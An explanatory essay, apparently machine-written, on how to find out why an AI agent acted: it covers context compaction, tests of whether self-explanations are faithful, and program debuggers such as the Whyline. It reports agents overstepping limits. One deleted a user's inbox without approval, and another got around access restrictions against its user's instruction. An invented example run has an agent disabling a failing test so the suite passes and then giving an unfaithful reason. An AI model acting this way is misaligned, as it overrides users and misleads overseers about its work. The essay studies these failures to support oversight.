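# Asking why an AI agent acted: tracing its run compared with trusting its own account

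## Agents, their trajectories and three meanings of "why"

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop, choosing an action, calling a tool to carry it out and reading the result before choosing again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, sort mail and run experiments, often for hours with nobody watching. Sooner or later an agent does something its user did not expect, and the user wants to know why.

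A person or a program can look for an answer by tracing the record of the run backwards from the action, much as programmers trace a bug. A person can also ask the agent, which will reply in fluent prose. The two answers do not always agree, and which one to believe depends partly on what the person meant by "why".

### How an agent runs

The model is only one part of an agent. A language model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or run a command. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex step by step. The harness first assembles an input: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. It sends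 this input to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the input and sends the whole, longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

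Many models also write reasoning text before they act, but users cannot always read it. In Codex, the reasoning comes back as a short readable summary and an encrypted version that only the server can decode.

The text that the model receives at one step is its context. Codex makes every request self-contained, so the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and anything it is to take into account has to be in the context. The agent's next action therefore depends only on the context, the model's training and chance in its choice of words.

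A trajectory is the ordered record of one run: the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results, memory operations and messages. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write it as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t what it observes as a result. Early in a run the trajectory and the context are nearly the same text. Later they come apart, because the harness rewrites the context.

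It does so because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) for one call. To keep a long run going, the harness replaces earlier parts of the context with a shorter summary, which the model itself usually writes. This process is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as starting when ℓ(H), the length of the history H, reaches a chosen fraction α of the model's limit L, or ℓ(H) ≥ αL. A compactor C then produces a summary C(H), and the model works from C(H) instead of H. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long runs rather than a last resort at the limit. In Codex the compacted context includes an encrypted item, so even a user with the complete log cannot read everything the model carried forward.

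Summaries lose some things far more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code that derives from the original or wraps it. On average, the first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, and nothing restates a rule that has dropped out. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. The researchers think newer models may simply write better summaries.

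They also looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. In these sessions, the summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal and its own progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and a rule about conduct is needed "only to continue correctly".

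Some agents also save information from their context as notes in files, which they can read back even after compaction. A lead agent can hand part of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context. Anthropic reports that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. If the summary is wrong, the error began in the sub-agent's context, which the lead agent never saw.

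### Why long runs are hard to oversee

The obvious obstacle is length. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large software jobs, such as building a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. The median run took 2,347 steps, and the average run used 27.2 million tokens. The token figure counts the context again each time the harness sends it, so there is much less distinct text, but still more than a supervisor will read. The researchers themselves used a language model to check 1,300 such runs for cheating.

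Long runs also weaken the usual safeguard of blocking forbidden actions and asking a person to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose runs could last hours, days or weeks, and concludes that checking single actions is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. In one case, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the instructions for the project it was working on were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so.

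Overseers of such a run may all ask why the agent acted, but they need different answers. Someone who must approve an action needs to know within seconds, before anything happens, what prompted the command and whether the user's request covers it. An investigator arrives after the damage, has time to read logs and re-run parts of the work, and wants to find what to fix. An auditor reviews many runs, most of which had no problems, to check whether the agents had the authority and the evidence for what they did.

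### Three questions in one word

"Why did it do that?" can be a question about an action's origin (where its content came from), its dependence (what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently) or the reason for it (what counted in its favour). *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and Zhang of the compaction study), draws a similar distinction between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it.

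Origin is the easiest to establish because it is largely a matter of record-keeping. Suppose an agent reads in a project's documentation that a server listens on port 8080 and writes 8080 into a settings file. The number came from the documentation, but 8080 is also a common default that the model learned in training, so the agent might well have written it without the documentation. In that case, the action did not depend on the documentation even though the number came from there.

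Dependence is harder to establish, because it concerns a run that did not take place. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an agent deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. Her explanation implies that the agent would have waited if the instruction had still been in its context, which is a claim about dependence. The claim is plausible, but her post describes no test of it.

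Wang and colleagues tried something close to this in their compaction study. They gave an agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, a similar inbox and a similar instruction, let the context reach 100,000 tokens, compacted it and told the agent to continue. Over 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. By their count, it did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

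So far this supports Yue's account. But when the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, without changing the summary or the mailbox, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. The lost instruction made a large difference, but it was not the whole cause. In the session that the paper prints as an illustration, the summary had also turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam. The experiment also shows how an action usually depends on context. A model's output varies from one draw to the next, so a change in the context tends to shift the probability of an action and seldom switches it on or off.

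An action can depend on something that is not a reason for it. Suppose an agent needs a software library, a search tool returns ten suitable ones in alphabetical order, and the agent installs the first. If the list had been reversed, the agent would have installed the tenth instead. Its choice depended on the order of the list, which is not a reason to prefer any of the libraries. The survey makes the general point that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

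Suppose the same agent says it chose the library for its permissive licence. The licence is permissive, and that is a good reason to use the library. But if all ten libraries have the same licence, it cannot be what made the agent choose this one. The agent's statement is a rationale, its own account of why it acts. A rationale is faithful if it names what the action really depended on. It can be true of the world and convincing to a reader without being faithful. Chaduvula and colleagues say that reasoning text is self-reported and can diverge from whatever drove the behaviour.

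An overseer can check whether the context contained anything that supported the action and, separately, whether the agent said it was acting on that. An auditor may care far more about the first check than the second. Neither check requires deciding whether a language model has reasons in the sense that people do.

### An invented run

The following run of a coding agent is invented. It is short and contains a conflict between a user's instruction and a project's own notes, much like the one OpenAI encountered. A test is a small program that checks whether software behaves as it should, and a test suite is the collection of a project's tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change in the code.

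1. The user asks the agent to get the test suite to pass, and tells it to ask before editing any tests.
2. The agent reads a note in the project's files. According to the note, a test named test_dates is flaky and may be skipped.
3. The agent runs the suite, and test_dates fails.
4. The context grows too long and the harness compacts it. The summary keeps the content of the note and drops the instruction to ask first.
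5. The agent writes that test_dates is outdated.
6. It disables test_dates, and the suite passes.
7. The user later asks why. The agent answers that the test checked behaviour the software no longer requires.

The user has two questions. Why did the agent disable the test? And why didn't it ask first?

The origin of the idea, the first meaning, seems plain enough. The suggestion to skip test_dates is in the note, and a provenance graph, which draws the run with typed links between its steps and texts, would connect the note to step 6 through the summary. It is much less clear what the action depended on. Without the note, the agent might have repaired the code, or it might have disabled the test anyway, since the user had asked for a passing suite and this was the quickest way to get one. The run also contains two reasons that do not match. The reason given in the note is that the test is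 flaky, or unreliable, while the agent's reason is that the test is outdated, meaning that it checks for the wrong thing. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 shows that the test is outdated. The agent gives much the same reason at steps 5 and 7, but that is weak support, because its earlier remark may still be in the context when it answers the user.

The second question is why the agent didn't ask, and compaction at step 4 is one possible answer. It removed the user's instruction from the context, and Salle and colleagues found that summaries lose this kind of rule about how to work. But the coding agent might have taken "may be skipped" as enough permission even if the instruction had remained. The inbox agent sometimes went ahead with the instruction restated in its context, and OpenAI's model put a project's instructions before its user's. The trajectory also offers no obvious place to start looking.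 An investigator can trace the inputs that led to disabling the test at step 6, but the log has no entry for not asking.

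## When an answer to "why" is faithful, and how to test it

At step 7 the coding agent told its user that test_dates checked behaviour the software no longer requires. That explanation is faithful if it names what the action really depended on, whether or not the user finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and argue for judging plausibility separately from faithfulness.

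*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone with a green bag enters a building, and had to judge whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It answered that this was uncertain. The researchers then changed "the building" to "the greyish building". The model now answered, with 94% probability, that the man was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies this. The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't account for the changed answer, because the man was sweeping the ground in the first version too. An explanation that cited the greyish building would have been more faithful but less convincing.

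A reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that an insertion that sways one model may not affect another, so the same explanation can be faithful when one model gives it and unfaithful when the other does.

### Completeness, level and timing

A faithful explanation can leave out some of what happened inside the model, but according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, it must include every causally important factor and get the relations between them right. Suppose the coding agent had answered that the project's note allows skipping the test. That could be true and still leave out the user's demand for a passing suite, without which the agent might never have acted on the note.

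Researchers disagree about whether such an answer is unfaithful or merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text about a model's computation must omit something, and that an explanation is detailed enough if an observer could reproduce the decision from it. To try to tell the two faults apart, they asked for many explanations of the same decision. When the prompt included an answer suggested by a professor, further attempts often produced an explanation that mentioned the professor. When the same hint was in the prompt's metadata, small models hardly ever mentioned it, however many times they tried, which makes brevity a less likely reason for the omission. The distinction matters less for oversight, because even a merely incomplete answer could omit the factor the user would have objected to.

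An explanation can also be right at one level of detail and wrong at another. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. That was wrong, but the less detailed answer "It added the two numbers" would have been true. In the coding run, a correct answer might be a sentence (the note's "may be skipped"), a step (the compaction) or a motive (getting the suite to pass), though the motive would be little help to an engineer who has to repair the harness.

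Only an explanation given before an action can influence it. The agent's remark at step 5 was in its context when it disabled the test at step 6, so the action may have depended on the remark. Siegel and colleagues call such dependence causal faithfulness. The answer at step 7 came after the action, but it may still describe the decision correctly, which they call explanatory faithfulness.

### Removing, keeping and inserting factors

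The most direct test is to remove the factor that an explanation names and see whether the action changes. Its counterpart is to keep that factor, remove the rest and see whether the action stays. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their answers, scores both as differences in probability:

necessity = p(action | whole context) − p(action | context without the factor)

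sufficiency loss = p(action | whole context) − p(action | the factor alone)

Suppose an investigator samples the coding agent's next action 100 times from the context just before step 6, and the agent disables test_dates 80 times. When the note's content is removed from the summary, it does so 35 times, so the necessity score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. If the agent still disables the test 70 times with only the note kept, the sufficiency loss is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Together, the large drop and the small loss would support an explanation that names the note.

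An agent can do nothing sensible without a task, so "alone" cannot be taken literally. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the output no matter what evidence remains. The investigator must therefore keep the request and the tool list, and remove only the rival candidates.

Both tests need somebody to name a factor first. Other researchers plant factors themselves and check which ones appear in the explanation. In an early version of this method, the experimenter inserted a word and, if the decision changed, looked for the word in the explanation. A model could pass every time by repeating its entire input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues that a useful explanation must also leave out what had no effect, and replaces the pass-or-fail result with a correlation. Siegel and colleagues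 simplified this into the phi-correlational counterfactual test, or Phi-CCT. The experimenter records a decision, inserts a word, runs the model again in a fresh context, and notes whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation contains the word. The score is the correlation between these two yes-or-no values over many insertions.

For the coding agent, the insertions could be remarks in the project's files, one per run: that the release is tomorrow, say, or that the date library is old. These are invented counts for 40 runs:

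| | Explanation names the remark | Explanation does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Remark changed the decision | 6 | 4 |
| Remark did not change it | 6 | 24 |

Phi-CCT = (6 × 24 − 4 × 6) / √(10 × 30 × 12 × 28) = 120 / 317.5 ≈ 0.38

A score of 1 would mean the agent named exactly the remarks that mattered, and a score of 0 would mean its explanations gave no information about which remarks mattered. An agent that named all 40 remarks would score 0 here, although it would have had a perfect record on the early version.

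Phi-CCT can fall simply because fewer remarks matter, which is a weakness. The agent named 60% of the remarks that mattered and 20% of those that did not. If it kept both rates but only 10 of 1,010 remarks mattered, Phi-CCT would fall to 0.10, because false mentions would far outnumber true ones. Rare effects are normal in practice. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, which is calculated from the two rates at several explanation lengths and does not depend on how rare the effects are. Both measures are based only on whether the explanation mentions the word, so an agent could get credit for mentioning tomorrow's release without giving it as a reason.

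### Predicting what the agent would do

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help somebody else predict the model's decisions in similar cases. This property is called simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test it in four steps. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers pick another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. Then they compare both predictions with what the first model actually answers. Over many cases this gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

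NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors and NSG is 0.33. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The test can show that a model does not follow a principle it states. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing straight would kill the women, it swerved.

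A user could test the coding agent's answer in the same way. If the agent disabled test_dates because the test was outdated, it should leave the test enabled when the project's specification plainly requires the behaviour being checked. The user can add that requirement to the specification, run the agent again and check whether it still disables the test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates this approach by having a language model turn each explanation into predictions, then running the explained model to check them. An explanation that implies very little could still score well, so the paper measures informativeness separately.

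### Cases that defeat the tests

Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing one factor at a time would suggest that neither contributed to the fire, since the forest still burns each time. The definition in Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) handles this by asking whether the fire would depend on the lightning if something else were different, here if nobody had dropped the match. Halpern also gives each factor a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. The lightning gets 1/2. A voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6, since five others would have to switch sides before that vote was decisive. Under the later definition used in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness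 Maps* (2026), only the lightning and the match together count as a cause, but each still has a responsibility of 1/2.

The coding run could easily be such a case. The note's permission and the demand for a passing suite may each be enough on their own, so deleting the note or softening the demand may change nothing unless an investigator does both at once. That is manageable with two candidate causes, but ten have 1,023 possible combinations.

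In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for long documents, which often repeat a fact in a chart, a paragraph and a summary. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked either the listed source of the fact or every copy they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was masked but not when every known copy was. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large. Even masking every known copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model had read. *Jevidence* (2026) adds that removing passages one at a time also fails as a test when the model could have answered without the document.

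An edit can also change the action just by making the context strange. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably after an edit because the text no longer resembles its usual input, and that distinguishing this from a real dependence on the edited content is an open problem. Siegel and colleagues had another model rate their insertions for naturalness and found many odd sentences even among the best 20%, so they kept only the top 5%. In the coding run, cutting the note could leave a summary that refers to advice it no longer contains. Replacing the note with an equally long one about something else would be safer, and the investigator could make an irrelevant edit of the same size as a control.

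Simulatability has a different weakness, because an explanation can predict a model's answers while misdescribing how it computes them. Someone who believed Claude's story about carrying the one, for example, would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer, NSG fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. Most of the predictive value was therefore available to an outsider making a good guess, though the remaining gap may be evidence, as they argue, that models know something about themselves that outsiders do not. A wrong account of the computation hardly matters to a user who wants to know what the agent will do next, but it could mislead an engineer trying to fix the cause.

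Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people which explanations are faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human labels measure plausibility instead. Passages that people mark as the reasons for an answer are also a poor standard, since *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds that they do not always score well on necessity or sufficiency. Researchers still use human judgments, however. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), for instance, evaluates its metrics against human labels throughout. A careful reader can notice when written reasoning contradicts the answer that follows it, but would have had no reason to suspect the mention of the greyish building.

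Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, evaluated tests of faithfulness without human judges. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that the capital of France is Berlin or that it is London. Both copies deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. A working test should rate the explanation that matches the copy as more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on two models, and every test often did no better than chance. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave a yes or no.

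### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own behavior. The same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so a different result after the input is edited may be due to chance. Even removing a comma can change a model's decision, and so can asking for an explanation. A model may also ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks odd. The paper recommends judging explanations by whether they help people act well, but it concedes that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a test of faithfulness is still needed.

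Some of these objections are stronger than others. If the evidence cited in a model's explanation didn't affect its decision, the explanation is unfaithful and the test has correctly detected this, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge. If changing a comma changed the decision, the decision did depend on the comma, even if knowing that isn't useful. Random variation is a more serious problem, but repeated runs can measure it.

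Mayne and colleagues offer the best reply so far. They use real records instead of doctored sentences, and count only how much the explanation improves predictions. They also estimated the effect of chance by drawing many answers to each question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only 0.78, and the explanations reached 0.36. Chance therefore accounts for about a third of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

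This is a better defense of simulatability than of the other tests, whose results can conflict. In Zaman and Srivastava's study of hints, explanations that failed one test because they didn't mention a hint often passed another that checked whether the written reasoning affected the answer. For some models, more than half did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes such conflicts to the tests' different assumptions and considers their validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether explanations are faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether they are faithful without qualification.

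Mayne and colleagues' evidence also comes from choices between two answers, mostly about short records, and NSG is an average. Across their models, 5–15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The coding agent's user can't learn from a good average whether "the test is outdated" is one of those explanations. Rerunning the agent without the note, without the pressure to pass and without both, often enough to rule out chance, gives more direct evidence about a single action.

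## Asking a program why: the Whyline debugger

Amy Ko and Brad Myers built the Whyline, a debugger that lets a programmer ask "why did this happen?" or "why didn't that happen?" and works out an answer from a recording of the program's run. A recording of a single run is often enough because an ordinary program's code fixes how each step leads to the next. To find out what one action of a language-model agent depended on, an investigator has to rerun the agent many times.

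Programmers usually start debugging with a question about something visible, such as why a button does nothing, but the usual tools don't let them ask it. A breakpoint pauses the program at a line the programmer chooses, and a print statement displays a value the programmer chooses, so both require a guess about which code is responsible. Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010) that developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time.

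Wrong guesses can also create new bugs. In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers (2004) studied people programming in Alice, a language for building animated 3D worlds, and found that half of all errors came from false assumptions made while debugging an earlier error. In their alternative, which they call interrogative debugging, the programmer asks about the program's visible output and the tool finds the relevant code.

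In one example, a programmer called Ellen was building a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he didn't. She chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" from a menu, and the Whyline showed her the condition that had prevented it. Pac had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him. Her code was correct, and she had misread the game. Without that answer, she might have searched for a bug that didn't exist.

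### From a recording to a menu of questions

The later version of the Whyline works on programs in Java, a language that professional developers use. As the program loads, the tool inserts instructions that log 55 kinds of event, including assignments, calls to methods (named blocks of code), branches and mouse clicks, along with many of the values involved. The tool also saves the source code and some code that the program referred to but never loaded, because a "why didn't" question may be about that code.

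The Whyline uses this log to redraw everything the program displayed. The programmer moves a slider to the right moment, clicks on a shape or a piece of text, and gets a menu of questions about it. To build the menu, the tool traces which variables and methods can affect that kind of output. It leaves out those whose classes the programmer's own code neither defines nor mentions, so the menu might include a button but not the hidden helper that draws it. The menu also limits "why didn't" questions to things the code could have done, because an endless number of things don't happen in any run.

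Ko and Myers tried the Whyline on a 500-line painting program whose color sliders produced the wrong colors. A user clicks on a badly colored stroke and asks why it has that color. The answer leads to the line that created the color, where the programmer had used the green slider's value for the blue component.

### Answering "why did"

The Whyline answers a "why did" question by using program slicing to work backwards from the event. Tip (1994), in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques*, defines a slice as the parts of a program that could affect the values at a chosen point, and credits Weiser (1979) with the original definition. A static slice must account for every possible input. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, introduced the dynamic slice, which covers one run on one input and can be much smaller.

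Korel and Laski call the path a program actually took its trajectory, and they trace two relations backwards along it. A step has a data dependence on the step that last set a value it uses, and a control dependence on the test that decided whether it would run. Both appear in this small program, which works out the status of a test suite:

```
1  failed = count_failing_tests()
2  skipped = count_skipped_tests()
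3  status = "pass"
4  if failed > 0:
5      status = "fail"
```

Suppose one test fails, so the program ends with the status "fail". Line 5 set that status. It ran only because the condition at line 4 was true (a control dependence), and line 4 used the number from line 1 (a data dependence). The dynamic slice is therefore lines 1, 4 and 5. It excludes line 2 because nothing uses the number of skipped tests, and line 3 because line 5 replaced its value. A static slice would also include line 3, because that line sets the final status when no test fails.

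A slice can include more than what the result causally depended on. If a line multiplies a number by zero, the slice includes that number, even though changing it would not have changed the product. Korel and Laski note that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, so a practical algorithm may keep lines that made no difference.

A dynamic slice can also contain too little. If no test fails, the status is "pass", which line 3 set, so the slice contains only line 3. But the status also depended on line 1, because a failing test would have changed the status. Line 1 affects the status through line 5, which never ran and so left no event to trace. To find this dependence, a programmer has to ask why the status *didn't* become "fail".

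Slices of large programs can be long, so the Whyline's timeline shows only a few events from a slice at once. For each event, it offers follow-up questions, such as where a value came from or why a line ran.

### Answering "why didn't"

Before explaining why something didn't happen, the Whyline checks whether it did. A shape may have changed color and changed back before the programmer noticed. If the line of code in question didn't run, the tool searches for what kept the program from reaching it. A condition may have been false, an error may have ended the method early, or nothing may have called the method that contains the line. In the last case, the tool searches for why each piece of code that could have called the method didn't run.

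When a programmer expected one value but saw another, the Whyline compares the path the expected value would have taken with the path the actual value took, and looks for where they diverge. In the small program above, a user might ask why the status isn't "pass" when one test has failed. Line 3 set it to "pass", but line 5 then overrode it. If line 3 had never run, the tool would explain that instead.

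Ko and Myers distinguish three kinds of answer. The programmer's assumption may be false, because the event did happen. The event may always happen, or it may be impossible, for instance because no code calls the method. Otherwise, the answer is a chain of events and conditions that led to the output. False assumptions are common. When five people tried the Alice version, 7 of their 24 questions were based on one.

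"Why didn't" answers are less certain than "why did" answers because they depend on the Whyline knowing every way the program could have reached a line. Java programs can choose which method to call at run time, and the Whyline may miss such a call and wrongly report that nothing calls the method. *Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) describes these answers as a set of potential explanations rather than a definitive one. Several changes to the code could have made the missing event happen, and only the programmer can say which is right.

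### Did it help programmers?

Ko and Myers ran three studies, in which 24 people used the tool. In the 2004 study, master's students had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game in Alice with six required features. The five with the Whyline completed an average of 3.20 features, about 40% more than the 2.25 completed by the four without it. In six cases, someone in each group had made the same mistake, and the Whyline users found the cause faster by an average factor of 7.8. One programmer without the tool took 75 seconds to realize that no code made the ghost move, while one with it took 8 seconds.

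The factor of nearly eight is a rough estimate because it comes from six pairs of cases. The four people without the Whyline came from an earlier study, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions. The first person to use it, who quickly called it useless, had a version without "why didn't" questions.

The 2008 study used the faulty color sliders. Nine people using the Java version, most of them self-described novices, found the cause in a median of 4 minutes. Eighteen self-described experts in an earlier study had taken a median of 10 minutes with an ordinary programming tool. The novices tended to ask the Whyline the obvious question, why the line was that color. Experienced programmers who used the Whyline started by guessing a cause, such as a slider whose signal the program had ignored, and then searched the menu for a question that would test the guess. The study covered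 only one bug, which suited the tool because users could click on the wrong color.

The best evidence comes from *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009). Ko and Myers gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design program that none of them knew. Ten used the Whyline and ten used breakpoints in an otherwise identical interface, with 30 minutes per task. The first task was to find out how to remove a checkbox. All ten Whyline users and three breakpoint users succeeded, and the Whyline users took about half as long. The second task was to find out why a list left out classes that shared a name with another class. Four Whyline users succeeded, and none of the breakpoint users did.

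Ko and Myers summarize the result by saying that people using the Whyline had about three times as many successes and worked about twice as fast, though the speed difference comes only from the checkbox task. Neither group could edit the program, which programmers normally do while debugging. The Whyline was better at leading people to the faulty method than at helping them understand what was wrong with it, because it has no information on what the program is supposed to do.

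The 2009 participants asked hardly any "why didn't" questions, and some were frustrated that the answers could take most of a minute. In the 2004 study, 19 of the 24 questions were "why didn't" questions, and the users found 16 of the answers useful. The evidence that people benefit from "why didn't" answers therefore comes mainly from five people working in a simple language.

### Agents that store their reasons

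The Whyline can show which condition let a line run, but not the goal behind running it. Some older kinds of agent do record goals, because their programmers write goals, beliefs and plans as explicit data, in a design known as belief-desire-intention (BDI). In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) proposed answering why-questions about agents of this general type from the beliefs and other data behind their choices. In *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, Winikoff (2017) formally defined such questions and their answers for AgentSpeak, a language for BDI agents.

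An AgentSpeak plan has the form

+!t : G ← P,

which means that when goal t comes up and condition G is true, the agent may carry out the steps P. The interpreter, the software that runs the agent, tries the plans for a goal in order. It takes the first whose condition holds and moves on to another if that one fails. Winikoff counts as an explanation of a step any earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented it. For a step S in plan P, this gives

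why(S) = goal t came up ∧ G was true ∧ every earlier plan was inapplicable or had failed ∧ every step before S in P had succeeded,

where ∧ means "and". A programmer can then ask about any part of the answer, for instance why the agent believed G. The answer to that is usually the step that made G true, or else that G had been true from the start. If the programmer asks why the agent didn't do something that it in fact did, the answer is "actually I did".

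Winikoff demonstrates this with an agent that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. Near the end, the agent is holding a blue block and tries to pick up another, b2, which fails. When the programmer asks why it tried, the answer is that it had the goal of delivering blocks and that the plan's condition was true: b2 was blue, blue was the next color, and the agent was not holding b2. The programmer then asks why the agent believed it was not holding b2, and the answer is that this had been true since the start. This reveals that the condition only ruled out holding b2, when it should have ruled out holding any block.

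The agent's reason was a bad one, but the answer reported it accurately, because the interpreter had checked exactly that condition before starting the plan. Winikoff didn't test the debugger on users, and he left proving that the answers include every relevant choice to future work. He also deliberately omitted some explanations, because a belief may have survived only because many later steps went as they did, and listing them all would make the step that created it hard to find. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) take a related approach, in which a person and an agent share their versions of a run bit by bit until they find where the two differ.

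### What an exact answer requires

Both debuggers need code that a tool can read, steps with a fixed meaning and a complete record of the run. Ko and Myers report that in JavaScript, a tool can't identify every possible caller of a method without including many false ones, so "why didn't" answers become vague. They also report that if the recording leaves out a function, the tool can't trace a cause past that point. Complete recordings are also large. In one of their tests, a program that normally took 0.9 seconds to tidy up a web page generated 16.5 million events, and they considered recordings of more than a few minutes impractical.

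The harness of a language-model agent can meet all three conditions. It is ordinary software, its rules have fixed meanings, and it can log every context it sends and every reply it receives. In the invented coding run, a tool like the Whyline could show exactly why the user's instruction was missing at step 6. The context had grown long enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction.

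The model meets none of the three in the form these debuggers need. Its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody wrote a line of code that tells it to skip a test if a note allows it. The arithmetic on those numbers has a fixed meaning, so a tool could in principle record it and compute a slice. But in a typical model, each new word can draw on everything earlier in the context, so the slice would include nearly all of the context and wouldn't single out any part of it. The text also has no fixed effect. Korel and Laski assume that the input determines the trajectory, but a model that reads "may be skipped" may skip the test in one run and repair the code in another.

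An agent comes closest to meeting the condition of having a record, but users may not be able to read all of it. Codex, for example, encrypts its reasoning and compacted context. Even readable reasoning differs from an AgentSpeak condition, which an interpreter checks before the agent acts. The agent's remark at step 5 that test_dates is outdated looks like a stored reason, but no interpreter checked that it was true before letting the agent disable the test.

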